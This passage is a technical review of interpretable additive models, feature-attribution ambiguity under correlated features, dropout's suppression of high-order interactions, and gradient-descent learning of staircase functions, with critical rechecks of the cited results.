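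mLR performed poorly because it fits each feature's curve separately. Correlated features therefore each get the full effect of whatever they share, and a single weight per feature can only partly correct the double counting. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (Di Cecco, 2026) reports the same problem with neural networks on California house prices. Eight one-feature networks, trained separately and then combined linearly, had a test error of 0.499. Backfitting, a classical method that repeatedly refits each curve to what the other curves leave unexplained, reduced the error to 0.380 with the same kind of network.

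### An effect of race that appears in one model only

EBM and EBM-BF make a good comparison because they differ mainly in how they choose the next feature. One of the datasets, COMPAS, has six features for 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the task is to predict who will reoffend. EBM scored 74.3 and EBM-BF 74.5, with standard deviations of more than 1 point over five runs. Race and gender had visible effects on the predicted risk in EBM's curves but almost none in EBM-BF's. The algorithms also produced different curves for other features. For example, the predicted risk rose strongly with length of stay in the Spline model, but FLAM's curve was flat.

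Chang and colleagues attribute the difference in the race curves to greedy selection. EBM-BF uses most of its trees on the strongest features, which can account for part of the racial pattern if they are correlated with race. The flat curve is still faithful to the model, since changing only a defendant's race would hardly change EBM-BF's score. But it would mislead anyone who took it as evidence that the data contain no racial disparity.

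The EBM's curve doesn't settle that question either, because its height depends on how cyclic boosting divides credit among features. Chang and colleagues accept that there is no easy way to tell which model is closer to the causal truth, but they prefer the EBM because it makes a possible bias visible, so people can investigate it. That seems right for a first look at a dataset, where missing a bias does more harm than a false alarm.

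They also argue, on weaker evidence, that models which rely on few features predict worse for small groups. The next table reports cross-entropy loss, which is highest for confident wrong predictions, so lower values are better.

| Group in COMPAS | People | EBM loss | EBM-BF loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,172 | 0.586 | 0.589 | +0.49% |
| Black | 3,175 | 0.591 | 0.595 | +0.72% |
| White | 2,103 | 0.590 | 0.590 | −0.02% |
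| Other | 343 | 0.542 | 0.550 | +1.45% |
| Asian | 31 | 0.470 | 0.500 | +6.48% |
| Native American | 11 | 0.571 | 0.558 | −2.26% |

The largest increase in loss is for a group of 31 people. The study used 15% of the data for testing, so the test set would contain about five of them. It gives no error bars for the subgroup losses. In the smallest group, the loss went down.

On Adult, a census dataset of 32,561 people, EBM-BF's loss was 5.27% higher overall and 19.05% higher for the 271 people in the group "Other". Since the two models were not equally good overall, a better test was to remove race from the EBM and change nothing else. This raised the loss by 0.15% overall and by 0.02% for White people, but by 5.61% for the 311 people in the group "Indian/Eskimo". The result supports the narrower claim that a feature with almost no effect on average accuracy can matter a lot to a small group.

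### Measuring how many features a model relies on

To compare the algorithms on this point, Chang and colleagues introduced a measure called feature density. They reduce a trained model to its constant, then restore the curves one at a time, always choosing the one that lowers the error most. They rescale the error to run from 100 to 0 and plot it against the number of curves restored. The density is the area under this graph as a percentage of the total plot area. It is close to 0 if a few curves account for all of the reduction in error and close to 50 if many curves contribute equally.

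For example, if all the weight is on x1, one of the two copies, the absolute error goes from 100 to 0 and stays there, and the area is 25% (with many unused features, it would approach 0). If each copy has a weight of 1/2, the error goes from 100 to 50 to 0, and the area is 50%.

On average, XGB-L2 had the highest density (21.7), followed by EBM (20.4), logistic regression (19.4), Spline (19.3), XGB (18.8), FLAM (17.2) and EBM-BF (16.2). The highest and lowest values both come from boosted trees, so the rule for choosing the next feature affects density more than the use of trees does. In Chang and colleagues' figures, XGB is slightly below Spline, although they conclude that EBM and XGB have higher density than FLAM or Spline.

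Density does not reveal the disagreement about race on COMPAS. EBM and EBM-BF have similar densities, 18.3 and 17.0, even though the curve for race is nearly flat in one of them.

### Real and false jumps in intensive-care data

The algorithms can also produce different explanations of a feature that is independent of all the others, because they differ in the shapes they can fit. The MIMIC-II dataset covers 24,508 patients, about 12% of whom died. One feature, the PFratio, measures how well a patient's lungs move oxygen from the air into the blood. Doctors rarely measure it in healthier patients, and the missing values were filled in with the average, 332, so a large group of low-risk patients has exactly this value.

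EBM and FLAM both learned a sharp drop in risk at a ratio of 332. Spline cannot bend that quickly, so its curve was distorted between 300 and 600, and it underestimated the risk of patients in this range. The drop comes from record-keeping rather than physiology, but a doctor needs to know about it because a patient whose measured ratio really is 332 gets the same low score as patients whose ratio was never measured. The EBM's curve shows the drop, which lets a doctor see this danger.

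For systolic blood pressure, EBM and XGB learned dips in risk near 175, 200 and 225, but Spline and FLAM smoothed these dips away. Chang and colleagues suggest that doctors use these values as treatment thresholds, so patients just above one receive more aggressive care and die less often.

The paper's own experiment with artificial labels is a reason to be careful here. It used the real features but generated new outcomes from a fitted additive model, so the true curves were known. When a Spline model generated the outcomes, the true curve for blood pressure was smooth, but EBM and XGB still learned an abrupt jump at 225 and a drop at 175. These are two of the three values where the same algorithms had found dips in the real data.

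The treatment explanation may still be correct. Spline would have smoothed away any real dips before generating the artificial outcomes, so the experiment can't rule them out. But a dip in a tree-based curve alone doesn't establish a treatment effect, since the same algorithms put jumps at 175 and 225 even when there was no such effect. Records of who received which treatment would be much better evidence.

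### Are tree-based models the most trustworthy?

Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based GAMs as the best balance of accuracy, feature density and fidelity to the data. Their experiment with artificial labels tests fidelity directly. For six datasets, they generated labels from five kinds of model in turn (EBM, XGB, Spline, FLAM and logistic regression) and measured the distance between each fitted curve and the true one. They converted these distances to scores, with 100 for the best algorithm and 0 for the worst, then took each algorithm's lowest score across the five generators.

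Averaged over the six datasets, FLAM scored 53.8, XGB 52.2, EBM 38.1, Spline 35.1 and EBM-BF 22.8. FLAM doesn't use trees, and EBM-BF, which does, scored lower than Spline. EBM's lead over Spline depends on the pneumonia dataset, where EBM scored 40.0 and Spline 3.6. Spline scored higher than EBM on four of the six datasets, and without the pneumonia data it would average 41.4 to EBM's 37.7.

The recommendation is based on a table that ranks five algorithms on six properties and adds up the ranks, so a lower sum is better. The sum weights all six properties equally, although people who need an explanation may not value them equally. Feature density is the most debatable property, because many users prefer models that rely on few features. Recalculating the sums shows how much the recommendation depends on feature density.

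| | EBM | XGB | FLAM | Spline | LR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published sum of six ranks | 12.5 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 25.5 |
| Without feature density | 11.5 | 9 | 12 | 19.5 | 23 |
| With low density counted as better | 16.5 | 11 | 13 | 23 | 26.5 |

EBM and XGB do well on anomaly detection, another of the six properties, because of the jumps in the intensive-care data. Without anomaly detection and density, XGB has 7.5, FLAM 9 and EBM 10.

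(The ranking also omits something that would help EBM. On subsamples of the real data, XGB and FLAM had lower bias, meaning that their average prediction was closer to the outcomes, but their predictions varied more from one sample to the next. Anyone who wants curves that stay the same when the data change a little has a reason to prefer EBM.)

So the recommendation holds up well for XGB, less well for EBM, and not at all for trees in general. But Spline combined high accuracy with poor recovery of the true curves more often than the others did. This is a serious weakness, because choosing a model by accuracy alone is most likely to mislead when Spline is among the candidates.

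### How explainable boosting machines changed in 2024

According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, the documentation page for the regression version, EBMs have used greedy selection and smoothing by default since the release of 8 February 2024, so the learned curves may differ from those of the earlier, purely cyclic algorithm. Setting the parameter greedy_ratio to 0 gives roughly the old behaviour.

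An answer in *Some hyperparameter questions* on GitHub gives the reasons for the new default. Pure cycling gave some features too many steps and others too few, and some of the jaggedness of EBM curves apparently came from overfitting late in training. This could explain some of the false jumps from 2021, though nobody seems to have repeated that experiment with the new default.

The new hybrid algorithm sweeps through all the features to calculate their gains, then takes greedy steps using these values, even though they gradually go out of date. With 20 features and the current greedy_ratio of 10, it takes 200 greedy steps after each sweep. By default, the sweeps now update only the gains, not the model.

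This doesn't necessarily turn the EBM into EBM-BF. If two features are identical copies, boosting one lowers the gain of both, but the software updates the recorded gain only for the copy it has just used. The other copy still has its old, higher gain and should come next. On this description, the copies would take turns and end up with about half the weight each. The outcome is harder to predict when features are correlated but not identical.

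InterpretML's tuning guide says that values of greedy_ratio above 5 give similar model performance, but the COMPAS models show that similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar curves. A report on an EBM should therefore state the software version and the greedy_ratio value.

### When the data cannot identify the curves

Statisticians call the general problem concurvity. It occurs when a function of one feature can be closely approximated by a sum of functions of the others. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, distinguish it from a harmless ambiguity. Adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another changes nothing of substance, and *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) describes the usual remedy, which is to shift every curve so that its average is zero. Concurvity survives this remedy. If h1(x1) ≈ h2(x2),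 then for any number Δ the curves

f1(x1) + Δ·h1(x1) and f2(x2) − Δ·h2(x2)

give almost the same predictions as f1 and f2. For the two copies, weights of 101 and −100 fit as well as 0.5 and 0.5, so without further constraints even the direction of an effect is arbitrary.

*Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves the corresponding result for exact concurvity, where a family of curves describes the same expected outcome. It also notes that a linear model with more features than observations always has this problem. More flexible curves make concurvity more likely because more functions might match.

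Zhang and colleagues give an example with seven artificial variables. The target depends directly on X1, X5 and X6, but X5 is X3 squared plus a little noise. Neural additive models trained on X1, X5 and X6 had an error of 0.528, and those trained on X1, X3 and X6 had an error of 0.539, with standard deviations of about 0.01. Someone shown only one of these models would conclude either that X5 matters or that X3 matters, depending on which model they saw.

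One proposed solution penalizes correlation between the fitted curves. This selects one answer, but Zhang and colleagues note that when two features are identical, the choice between them is arbitrary. In another of their examples, a stronger penalty removed the linear correlation between two curves but left a nonlinear dependence. They conclude that experts should see several good models rather than one.

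Another approach averages explanations over many models. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, studied groups of five correlated features that were equally important by construction. As the number of trees grew, Shapley-based importance became more concentrated within a group in a single boosted model, but not when they averaged over independently trained models with the same total number of trees. They attribute the concentration to an advantage that the feature used first keeps in later rounds.

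That explanation needs more support. In a linear version with y = x1 + x2, a greedy step on x1 leaves an error that is more strongly correlated with x2, so the algorithm would choose x2 next. The concentration must come from something the linear version leaves out, such as noise or the shape of the trees. The models behind this finding used trees of depth 3 to 12, so it may not carry over to additive models.

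Averaging explanations across models also changes which model is explained. If absent features are treated the same way throughout, the average of the models' Shapley values equals the Shapley values of a model that averages their predictions. If a bank uses only one of those models, the averaged explanation may credit features that this model ignores. Even Caraker and colleagues' accuracy measure takes an equal split within each group as its target, which is a choice that the data do not determine.

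Confidence intervals address a different uncertainty. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) modified the EBM to average its trees instead of adding them. As the number of trees grows, the modified model approaches a form of ridge regression, which allowed them to derive an interval for each curve. In simulations with five correlated features, their intervals contained the true value 95% of the time, as intended. Intervals from refitting an ordinary EBM on resampled data were much narrower and contained the true value only 29% of the time.

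These intervals indicate how much a curve would move if we refitted the same kind of model to new data. They don't cover differences between algorithms. The proofs also require the features to be sufficiently distinct, a condition that near-copies violate. In the formula for the version that fits all features in parallel, two identical features get identical curves, as in ordinary ridge regression. Each copy then carries half the effect, and a narrow interval around each curve wouldn't show that another algorithm might have put the whole effect on one copy.

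Di Cecco made a more direct check by fitting three kinds of neural additive model and an ensemble of boosted stumps to California Housing and comparing their curves. The curves had similar shapes where data were plentiful and differed mainly in sparse regions, so additive models do not always contradict each other. The models still cannot all have learned the same function, since the stumps had a test error of 0.338 and the neural models had errors of 0.376 to 0.388.

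With the two copies, ridge regression and greedy boosting both converge and still disagree. This is a counterexample to Di Cecco's inference that if two procedures disagree about a curve where data are plentiful, at least one has not converged. The same paper describes the exception. The average numbers of rooms and bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8, so the data determine their joint effect much better than the separate curves. Agreement between algorithms on such curves may only mean that the algorithms are biased toward smooth functions. For strongly correlated features, the sum of the curves is safer to interpret than either curve alone.

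## Dropout: how random masking weakens high-order interactions

Tree depth and the additive form rule out some interactions before training starts. An ordinary neural network can combine all its features at once, so any limit on its interactions has to come from training. Dropout, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2012, may provide such a limit. It sets the values of randomly chosen units to zero at each training step. Lengerich and colleagues argue that this mainly weakens interactions among many features.

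### Masking features and masking hidden units

A neural network computes its output through layers of hidden units, which are numbers calculated from the layer before. Dropout at rate p multiplies each feature (input dropout) or each hidden unit (activation dropout) by a random mask that is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Users normally switch dropout off after training.

An interaction among k features can contribute in full only if the mask keeps all k of them. With independent masks, the probability of this is (1−p)^k. At p = 0.5, a main effect survives half the time and a four-way interaction survives 6.25% of the time. (The paper's text gives 12.5% for k = 4, which is the value for k = 3.)

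Activation dropout follows the same formula, but k counts hidden units instead of input features, and a single hidden unit can combine several features. For example, a unit that computes max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) returns the AND of two bits. Activation dropout keeps this unit with probability 1−p, while input dropout keeps both bits with probability only (1−p)². Activation dropout therefore gives less control over the interactions that a feature-based explanation would report.

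Lengerich and colleagues compare the survival probability with the number of possible k-way interactions among N features, which is N choose k. The next table makes this comparison for 25 features.

| Order k | Possible interactions | Survive at p = 0.5 | Number × survival, p = 0.5 | Number × survival, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50% | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 300 | 25% | 75 | 3 |
| 3 | 2,300 | 12.5% | 287.5 | 2.3 |
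| 4 | 12,650 | 6.25% | 790.6 | 1.3 |

Dropout shifts the balance towards low-order interactions but doesn't make all orders count equally. The paper describes the growth and the decay as effectively cancelling, but at p = 0.5 their product keeps growing up to k = 8. For pairs to count no more than main effects, p would have to be at least 0.917, which is far above the usual rates.

### The theorem and its correction term

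The formal result concerns a fixed function F, which functional ANOVA splits into effects f_u, one for each group of features u. If we mask the inputs at random and average the output over the masks, we get

Σ over u of [ (1−p)^|u| · f_u(X_u) + a_u(X_u) ]

where |u| is the number of features in the group. The correction term a_u collects what is left of the effect when the mask removes only some of its features, or all of them:

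a_u(X_u) = Σ over non-empty v⊆u of p^|v| · (1−p)^(|u|−|v|) · f_u(X_u with the features in v set to 0)

The paper swaps the two exponents, but the version given here is the correct probability of removing exactly the features in v. If f_u is a product, it becomes zero whenever one of its factors does, so the correction is zero and the shrinkage is exactly (1−p)^k.

The correction can undo the preference for low orders. Suppose a model computes AND of two fair bits, and dropout sets each bit to zero with probability 0.5. If the bits are coded as −1 and +1, zero is a neutral midpoint. Averaging over the masks then halves the main effects and cuts the interaction to a quarter, so the interaction's share of the variance falls from 1/3 to 1/9. If the bits are coded as 0 and 1, a masked bit looks the same as a bit that is off. The average output is then AND divided by 4, so all the effects shrink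 equally and the interaction's share stays at 1/3. The effect of input dropout therefore depends on what zero means for each feature, just as Shapley values depend on the baseline.

### What happens to a single product

The theorem describes a function that stays the same while we mask its inputs, whereas training changes the function. A small example, which is not in the paper, shows how much depends on an implementation detail. Suppose each feature is −1 or +1 with equal probability, the target is the product of k features, and the model is w times the product of the masked features. The average squared error is

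(1−p)^k · (1 − w)² + 1 − (1−p)^k

The best weight is w = 1 at any dropout rate p below 1, the same as without dropout. Dropout only scales the gradient, by a factor of (1−p)^k for a k-way product. At p = 0.5, the gradient for a four-way product is a sixteenth of its usual size, but with enough training the model still learns the product in full.

This is consistent with the paper's corollary that dropout shrinks gradient updates more for higher-order interactions, which amounts to lowering their learning rate. It is not consistent with the paper's claim that networks with different levels of input dropout converge to different optima however long they train. The claim holds only under a further condition, which one common practice satisfies.

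Standard dropout multiplies the numbers it keeps by 1/(1−p), so that their average stays the same, as Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, explain. The average of each feature is then right, but a product that survives is too large by a factor of 1/(1−p)^k. The error becomes

(1 − w)² + w² · [ (1−p)^(−k) − 1 ]

and the best weight is now (1−p)^k. Learning starts at full speed and stops short. After training, with the masks off, a model trained at p = 0.5 would output only 6.25% of a true four-way interaction, and more data would not help.

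The second part of this error is a ridge penalty whose strength grows with the order k. At p = 0.5, the strength is 1 for a main effect, 3 for a pair, 7 for a triple and 15 for a group of four. The k = 1 case matches an older result from *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013), which showed that dropout in generalized linear models, such as logistic regression, is approximately a ridge penalty on rescaled features.

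### Redundant features

Dropout doesn't always weaken interactions. The two-bit dataset from the first section contained only (0,0) with target 0 and (1,1) with target 1, and gradient descent fitted the weights (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to x1, x2 and their product. With input dropout and no rescaling, the model also sees (1,1) with one bit masked, and the target is still 1. The best weights are then (1, 1, −1) at any rate between 0 and 1. This function is OR, and its interaction relative to (0,0) is −1, compared with 1/3 before. (Rescaling at p = 0.5 gives a milder version, with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.25.)

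Dropout favours functions that still work when some features are missing. These functions have weaker interactions when the features carry independent information, but when the features duplicate each other, the best function has an interaction that prevents double counting. The model trained without dropout and the OR model have the same Shapley values at (1,1), but switching off one bit lowers the first model's output to 1/3 and doesn't change the output of OR.

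Dropout seems to have a similar effect on hidden units. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that when VGG-13, an image classifier, was trained with dropout, its components became more redundant, but the concepts they respond to became clearer. Because of this redundancy, removing a component to test its importance is likely to understate its role.

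### Reading interactions off with boosted trees

To test the argument on real networks, Lengerich and colleagues measured the networks' interactions using distillation, which means training a simpler model to imitate a network's outputs. They fitted boosted stumps (trees of depth 1) to the outputs, then trees of depth 2 to what the stumps had missed, then deeper trees. A tree's depth limits the order of the interactions it can represent, so they used the variance of each stage's output to measure the size of the effects of the corresponding order.

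They checked the method on networks trained to compute a product of one, two or three of five features. With only 100 samples for distillation, the shallow trees fitted the network poorly, so the deeper trees fitted what the shallow ones missed and the method overestimated high-order effects. The results improved with 1,000 samples and again with 10,000. The method did not overestimate low-order effects in any of these tests. This shortage of samples is easy to avoid, because a trained network can label any number of new inputs.

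Greedy trees of depth 2 may also miss a pair interaction when neither feature has a main effect, as they did with exclusive-or, so deeper trees fit it instead. This is more likely in the main experiments, which have 25 features, than in the check, which had five. Comparing dropout rates is still informative if the error is similar at each rate. But dropout also weakens the fitted function overall, which may change how accurately the trees approximate it, so the measured shares are less certain than the direction of the effect.

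### Noise, newsgroups and bicycles

The cleanest experiment trained networks on 1,500 samples with 25 random features and a target that was pure noise, so every effect they learned was spurious. In networks with three layers of 32 hidden units, both input and activation dropout reduced the total size of the learned effects, and the share of low-order effects rose steadily with the dropout rate. With 128 units per layer, input dropout worked just as well, but activation dropout had little impact. This fits the distinction between counting features and counting hidden units.

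If dropout suppresses interactions, less dropout should work better on tasks where interactions are important. To test this, the researchers added k features with random values between 0 and 1 to 20-Newsgroups, a collection of documents in 20 categories. They also added a 21st category, which was the correct label whenever all k new features were above 0.5. The test accuracies are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.04.

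| k | p = 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

Lengerich and colleagues give the best rates as 0.375, 0.25 and 0.125 for k = 1, 2 and 3. The best rate falls as k rises, as predicted, but the trend is weak, since 0.25 ties with 0.375 at k = 2 and with 0.125 at k = 3. Raising k also shrinks the new category, from about half of the documents at k = 1 to an eighth at k = 3, so the network has to rely more on the text. The rule is also an AND, which consists mostly of lower-order effects. If we treat each "above 0.5" condition as a fair coin flip, the three-way part accounts for only a seventh of the variance at k = 3.

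The best dropout rate was 0 on BikeShare, a dataset of bicycle rental demand in New York with real interactions between the hour, the day and the week. The paper presents this as evidence that dropout specifically regularizes interactions rather than acting as a generic regularizer. But BikeShare is large, and a network with plenty of data needs less regularization of any kind. The paper also recommends lower dropout rates for large datasets, so this result can't distinguish between the two explanations.

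### Weight decay and early stopping

Weight decay, a ridge penalty on the network's weights, is the obvious alternative to dropout. On the pure-noise data, strong weight decay had a modest effect on interactions, but above 0.2 the networks learned constant functions. The one-product example shows why the effect was modest. A ridge penalty on w is the same whatever the order of the product, whereas dropout with rescaling penalizes a four-way product 15 times as much as a main effect at p = 0.5. In a deep network the weights don't correspond to interactions as directly, which may be why weight decay had some effect on interactions.

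Early stopping means ending training before the network has fully fitted the data. According to Lengerich and colleagues, it doesn't specifically target interactions either, but it works well with dropout. If dropout slows the learning of high-order interactions, stopping early leaves them less time to develop. In the same way, dropout without rescaling could have a lasting effect in the one-product example, even though it leaves the best weight unchanged.

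The experiment used noisy targets based on three functions: sin(x1) + cos(x2), sin(x1)·cos(x2) and sin(x1)·cos(x2)·x3. Networks with little dropout overfitted badly and relied on three-way interactions. The paper describes the functions as containing only main effects, only pair effects and only three-way effects, respectively, but the second and third descriptions are wrong by its own definition. For features spread evenly between −1 and 1, the cosine averages 0.84 rather than 0, so about 97% of the variance of the second function is a main effect of x1, and about 97% of the variance of the third is a pair interaction between x1 and x3. The experiment is therefore good evidence that dropout suppresses spurious three-way effects, but it hardly tests how dropout affects real ones.

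### A test without trees

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, measured interactions by masking instead of distillation. For each pair of variables, they computed the masking formula with different sets of other variables present and averaged the results with Shapley weights. They report the average absolute value over many pairs. In networks trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, raising the dropout rate from 0 to 0.5 reduced this value by 61% in AlexNet but only 14% in VGG-11. At a rate of 0.9, it fell by 71% in VGG-11, but accuracy dropped from 61.9% to 28.5%. Dropout at 0.5 reduced the value by 35% in BERT, a transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models) trained to classify film reviews.

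They also tried penalizing interactions directly. In VGG-11, the penalty nearly eliminated interactions by the same measure and raised accuracy to 66.3%, compared with 60.9% with dropout at a rate of 0.5 and 61.9% with neither method. Dropout is thus a rather imprecise way to control interactions, even if that is part of what it does.

These results support the claim that dropout weakens interactions overall. They don't show that it weakens an interaction among five features more than one between two, because the averages mix all the contexts. Zhang and colleagues split the results by "order", but they use the word for the number of other variables present when they measure a pair's interaction. If a model is just the product of two features, their interaction has the same value at every order, whereas in a product of three features, the interaction between any two of them grows in proportion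 to the order.

Some related work defines order differently, as the number of other variables present around a pair. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) shows that averaging over masks removes high orders and only slightly affects low ones. If a mask always leaves 60 of 100 variables, no pair can have more than 58 others around it, so orders above 58 disappear. In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that image networks, transformers and others represent low and high orders strongly and middle orders weakly. They attribute this to the far larger number of possible middle-sized contexts, which makes the gradients from them less consistent. On that evidence, networks do not simply learn less as the context grows. This finding doesn't contradict the survival argument, because that argument counts the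 features in the interaction itself.

### Uncertainty estimates from dropout

Some practitioners leave dropout on after training, run the network many times on the same input, and treat the spread of the outputs as the model's uncertainty. This method assigns higher uncertainty to predictions that depend on interactions.

Suppose we apply rescaled input dropout to a model that has learned the product of k features perfectly. The output is (1−p)^(−k) times the correct value if dropout keeps all k features, and 0 otherwise. The output is correct on average, and its variance is (1−p)^(−k) − 1, the same expression as the ridge penalty. At p = 0.25, the variance is 0.33 for a single feature and 2.16 for a product of four. The model is correct in both cases, and more data would not reduce the difference in variance.

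Lengerich and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. They generated enough data for networks to learn products of up to four yes-or-no features, and refitting on resampled data confirmed that the networks' predictions were confident at every order. With a dropout rate of 0.25, the predictions for one feature barely changed, but those for the product of four became uncertain. The researchers advise similar caution about using dropout to measure how important each effect is.

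A high uncertainty score for a patient on four medicines may only mean that the prediction depends on all four medicines together. A doctor who sees the score might instead conclude that the model had too few similar patients to learn from. Refitting the model on resampled data, as in the experiment, would help tell these cases apart.

### Dropout in language models

Most recent large language models don't use dropout. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used a rate of 0.1, but the reports on LLaMA don't mention any. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained BERT and two sizes of Pythia with rates of 0 to 0.3. When the models saw the data only once, those without dropout did better on every measure of capability, including grammar and question answering. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training also gave worse results than using none.

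We would expect this from the interaction argument when models have little chance to overfit, but also from any account of dropout as a regularizer. Liu and colleagues did not measure interactions, but they found that one editing method, MEND, changed facts more successfully in BERT models trained without dropout, while another, ReFT, showed no difference. They suggest that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact. If so, an explanation that locates a fact in one place is more likely to be incomplete for a model trained with dropout.

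Dropout becomes useful again when data are scarce. Gao and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 120 passes over the same 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and measured its average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 46.83 |
| Random masking of input tokens | 47.98 |
| Weight decay raised from 0.1 to 0.5 | 49.95 |
| Dropout of 0.1 in the feed-forward layers | 51.30 |

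Masking tokens, the method closest to input dropout, gave the smallest gain. Weight decay gave about 70% of the gain from dropout, though it hardly targeted interactions in the earlier experiments. Better accuracy under dropout is therefore poor evidence that a language model had been relying on spurious high-order interactions.

The token masking in this comparison also differs from ordinary dropout because the masking rate varied at random between 0 and 1 from one text to the next. Averaged over these rates, a group of k tokens stays fully unmasked with probability 1/(k+1), compared with (1−p)^k at a fixed rate p. For ten tokens, that is 9%, compared with 0.1% at a fixed rate of 0.5. Variable masking should therefore weaken interactions among many words much less than fixed masking at 0.5, although the average rate is the same.

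A more direct test would compare the interactions of transformers trained with and without dropout. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) proposes a measure that might suit this purpose. It measures how much of the output is preserved when all the inputs are perturbed at once. In the simplest case, each input is −1 or +1, and with probability p we replace it with a fresh random choice of −1 or +1. The product of k inputs then has a correlation of (1−p)^k with its original value, so the measure discounts high-order interactions at the same rate as input dropout. Unlike distillation, it doesn't depend on how well a set of trees imitates the network.

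## Gradient descent: the order in which networks learn interactions

In the one-product example, dropout slowed the learning of high-order interactions. Even without dropout, gradient descent learns some interactions much sooner than others, so the interactions in a network depend on how long it trained. Emmanuel Abbe and co-authors have proved theorems about this for simple targets, and Quanshi Zhang's group has measured interactions in image and language networks during training.

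### How a main effect helps a network find an interaction

Suppose each input has d features, each independently −1 or +1 with equal probability, and only the first three matter. Compare two targets:

x1·x2·x3

x1 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3

Both targets contain the same three-way interaction. With this coding, a product has no lower-order effects, so the first target is a pure three-way interaction. The second also has a main effect and a pair interaction.

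Suppose a hidden unit computes σ(w1·x1 + … + wd·xd), where σ is a smooth function. Its weights start as random numbers of size about 1/√d. While the weights are small, the gradient for each one has roughly the following size, leaving out constants that depend on σ.

| Weight | Pull when the target is x1·x2·x3 | Pull when the target is x1 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3 |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | w2·w3 | 1 |
| w2 | w1·w3 | w1 |
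| w3 | w1·w2 | w1·w2 |

With the first target, the pull on each weight is a product of two small weights. If d is 100, the weights start near 0.1 and the pulls near 0.01, so no weight can grow quickly until the others have grown. With the second target, the main effect pulls on w1 at full strength from the start. Once w1 is large, the pair interaction pulls strongly on w2, and then the three-way interaction pulls strongly on w3.

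Abbe, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, proved that a special form of gradient-based training can learn such "staircase" functions in polynomial time. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, showed that a two-layer network can learn a target from a number of examples proportional to d only if the target is a sum of products that can be ordered so that each one brings in at most one new feature. The second target above meets this condition, but the first does not. Neither does x1 + x1·x2 + x3·x4, because x3·x4 brings in two new features. Any linear method with fixed features needs on the order of d³ examples to learn either of the two targets above.

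The condition is necessary and almost sufficient, the exceptions being targets whose coefficients balance exactly. In x1 + x2 + x1·x3 − x2·x3, for instance, the two interactions push w3 in opposite directions, and their effects cancel as long as w1 and w2 are equal. Almost any change to the coefficients prevents this cancellation.

These results assume independent features, a very wide network with a particular scaling of its weights, and training that uses each example only once.

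### Counting the new features

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended the idea to other targets with a measure called the leap. The leap is the largest number of new features that any one of the target's products adds, when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of training steps should grow as d^(leap − 1), or as d if that is larger. Each step uses one new example, so the number of examples is the same.

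| Target | Leap | Steps | With d = 100, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3 | 1 | d | 100 |
| x1·x2 | 2 | d | 100 |
| x1·x2·x3 | 3 | d² | 10,000 |
| x1·x2·x3·x4 | 4 | d³ | 1,000,000 |
| x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3·x4 | 2 | d | 100 |

Learning the three-way product takes about d² steps because the weights grow slowly at first and each step must be small. If the three weights all have size w, they grow at a rate of about w², so growing from 1/√d takes about √d units of time. Single examples are noisy, so the step size has to be about d^(−3/2) to keep the noise from overwhelming the weak gradient signal. Dividing the time by the step size gives about d² steps.

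Gradient descent needs little more training to learn a pairwise interaction than a main effect, which may seem surprising given how boosted trees behave. On exclusive-or, which is x1·x2 in this coding, a greedy tree gets no gain from its first split, but gradient descent starts from small random weights, which give it a weak gradient to follow. AND is even easier to learn. For two bits it equals (1 + x1)(1 + x2)/4, which contains both main effects, and an AND of any number of bits has a leap of 1.

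In one experiment, the target was the sum of x1 and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 features, with d = 100 features in total. The test error stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the network learned the next term. The four terms took roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps to learn, as predicted for leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5.

The general rule is still a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for a restricted set of target functions of Gaussian features. Their proof covers two-layer networks trained one layer at a time, with extra steps to keep the weights bounded. For Gaussian features, the leap also counts powers, so a cubic function of a single feature can have a leap of 3 without containing any interaction.

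### Using the same examples again

The assumption that each example appears only once matters because practitioners usually train on the same data many times. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) proved that repetition removes the barrier for many targets. With Gaussian inputs and a batch size proportional to d, two steps on the same batch can be enough even when the leap is large. This result disproved a conjecture by Abbe and co-authors about how much reuse could help.

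Reusing a batch lets the network learn from transformations of the target, such as its square. For example, if the target is x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3 on ±1 features, its square is 2 + 2·x3, which contains a main effect of x3 even though the target has no main effects.

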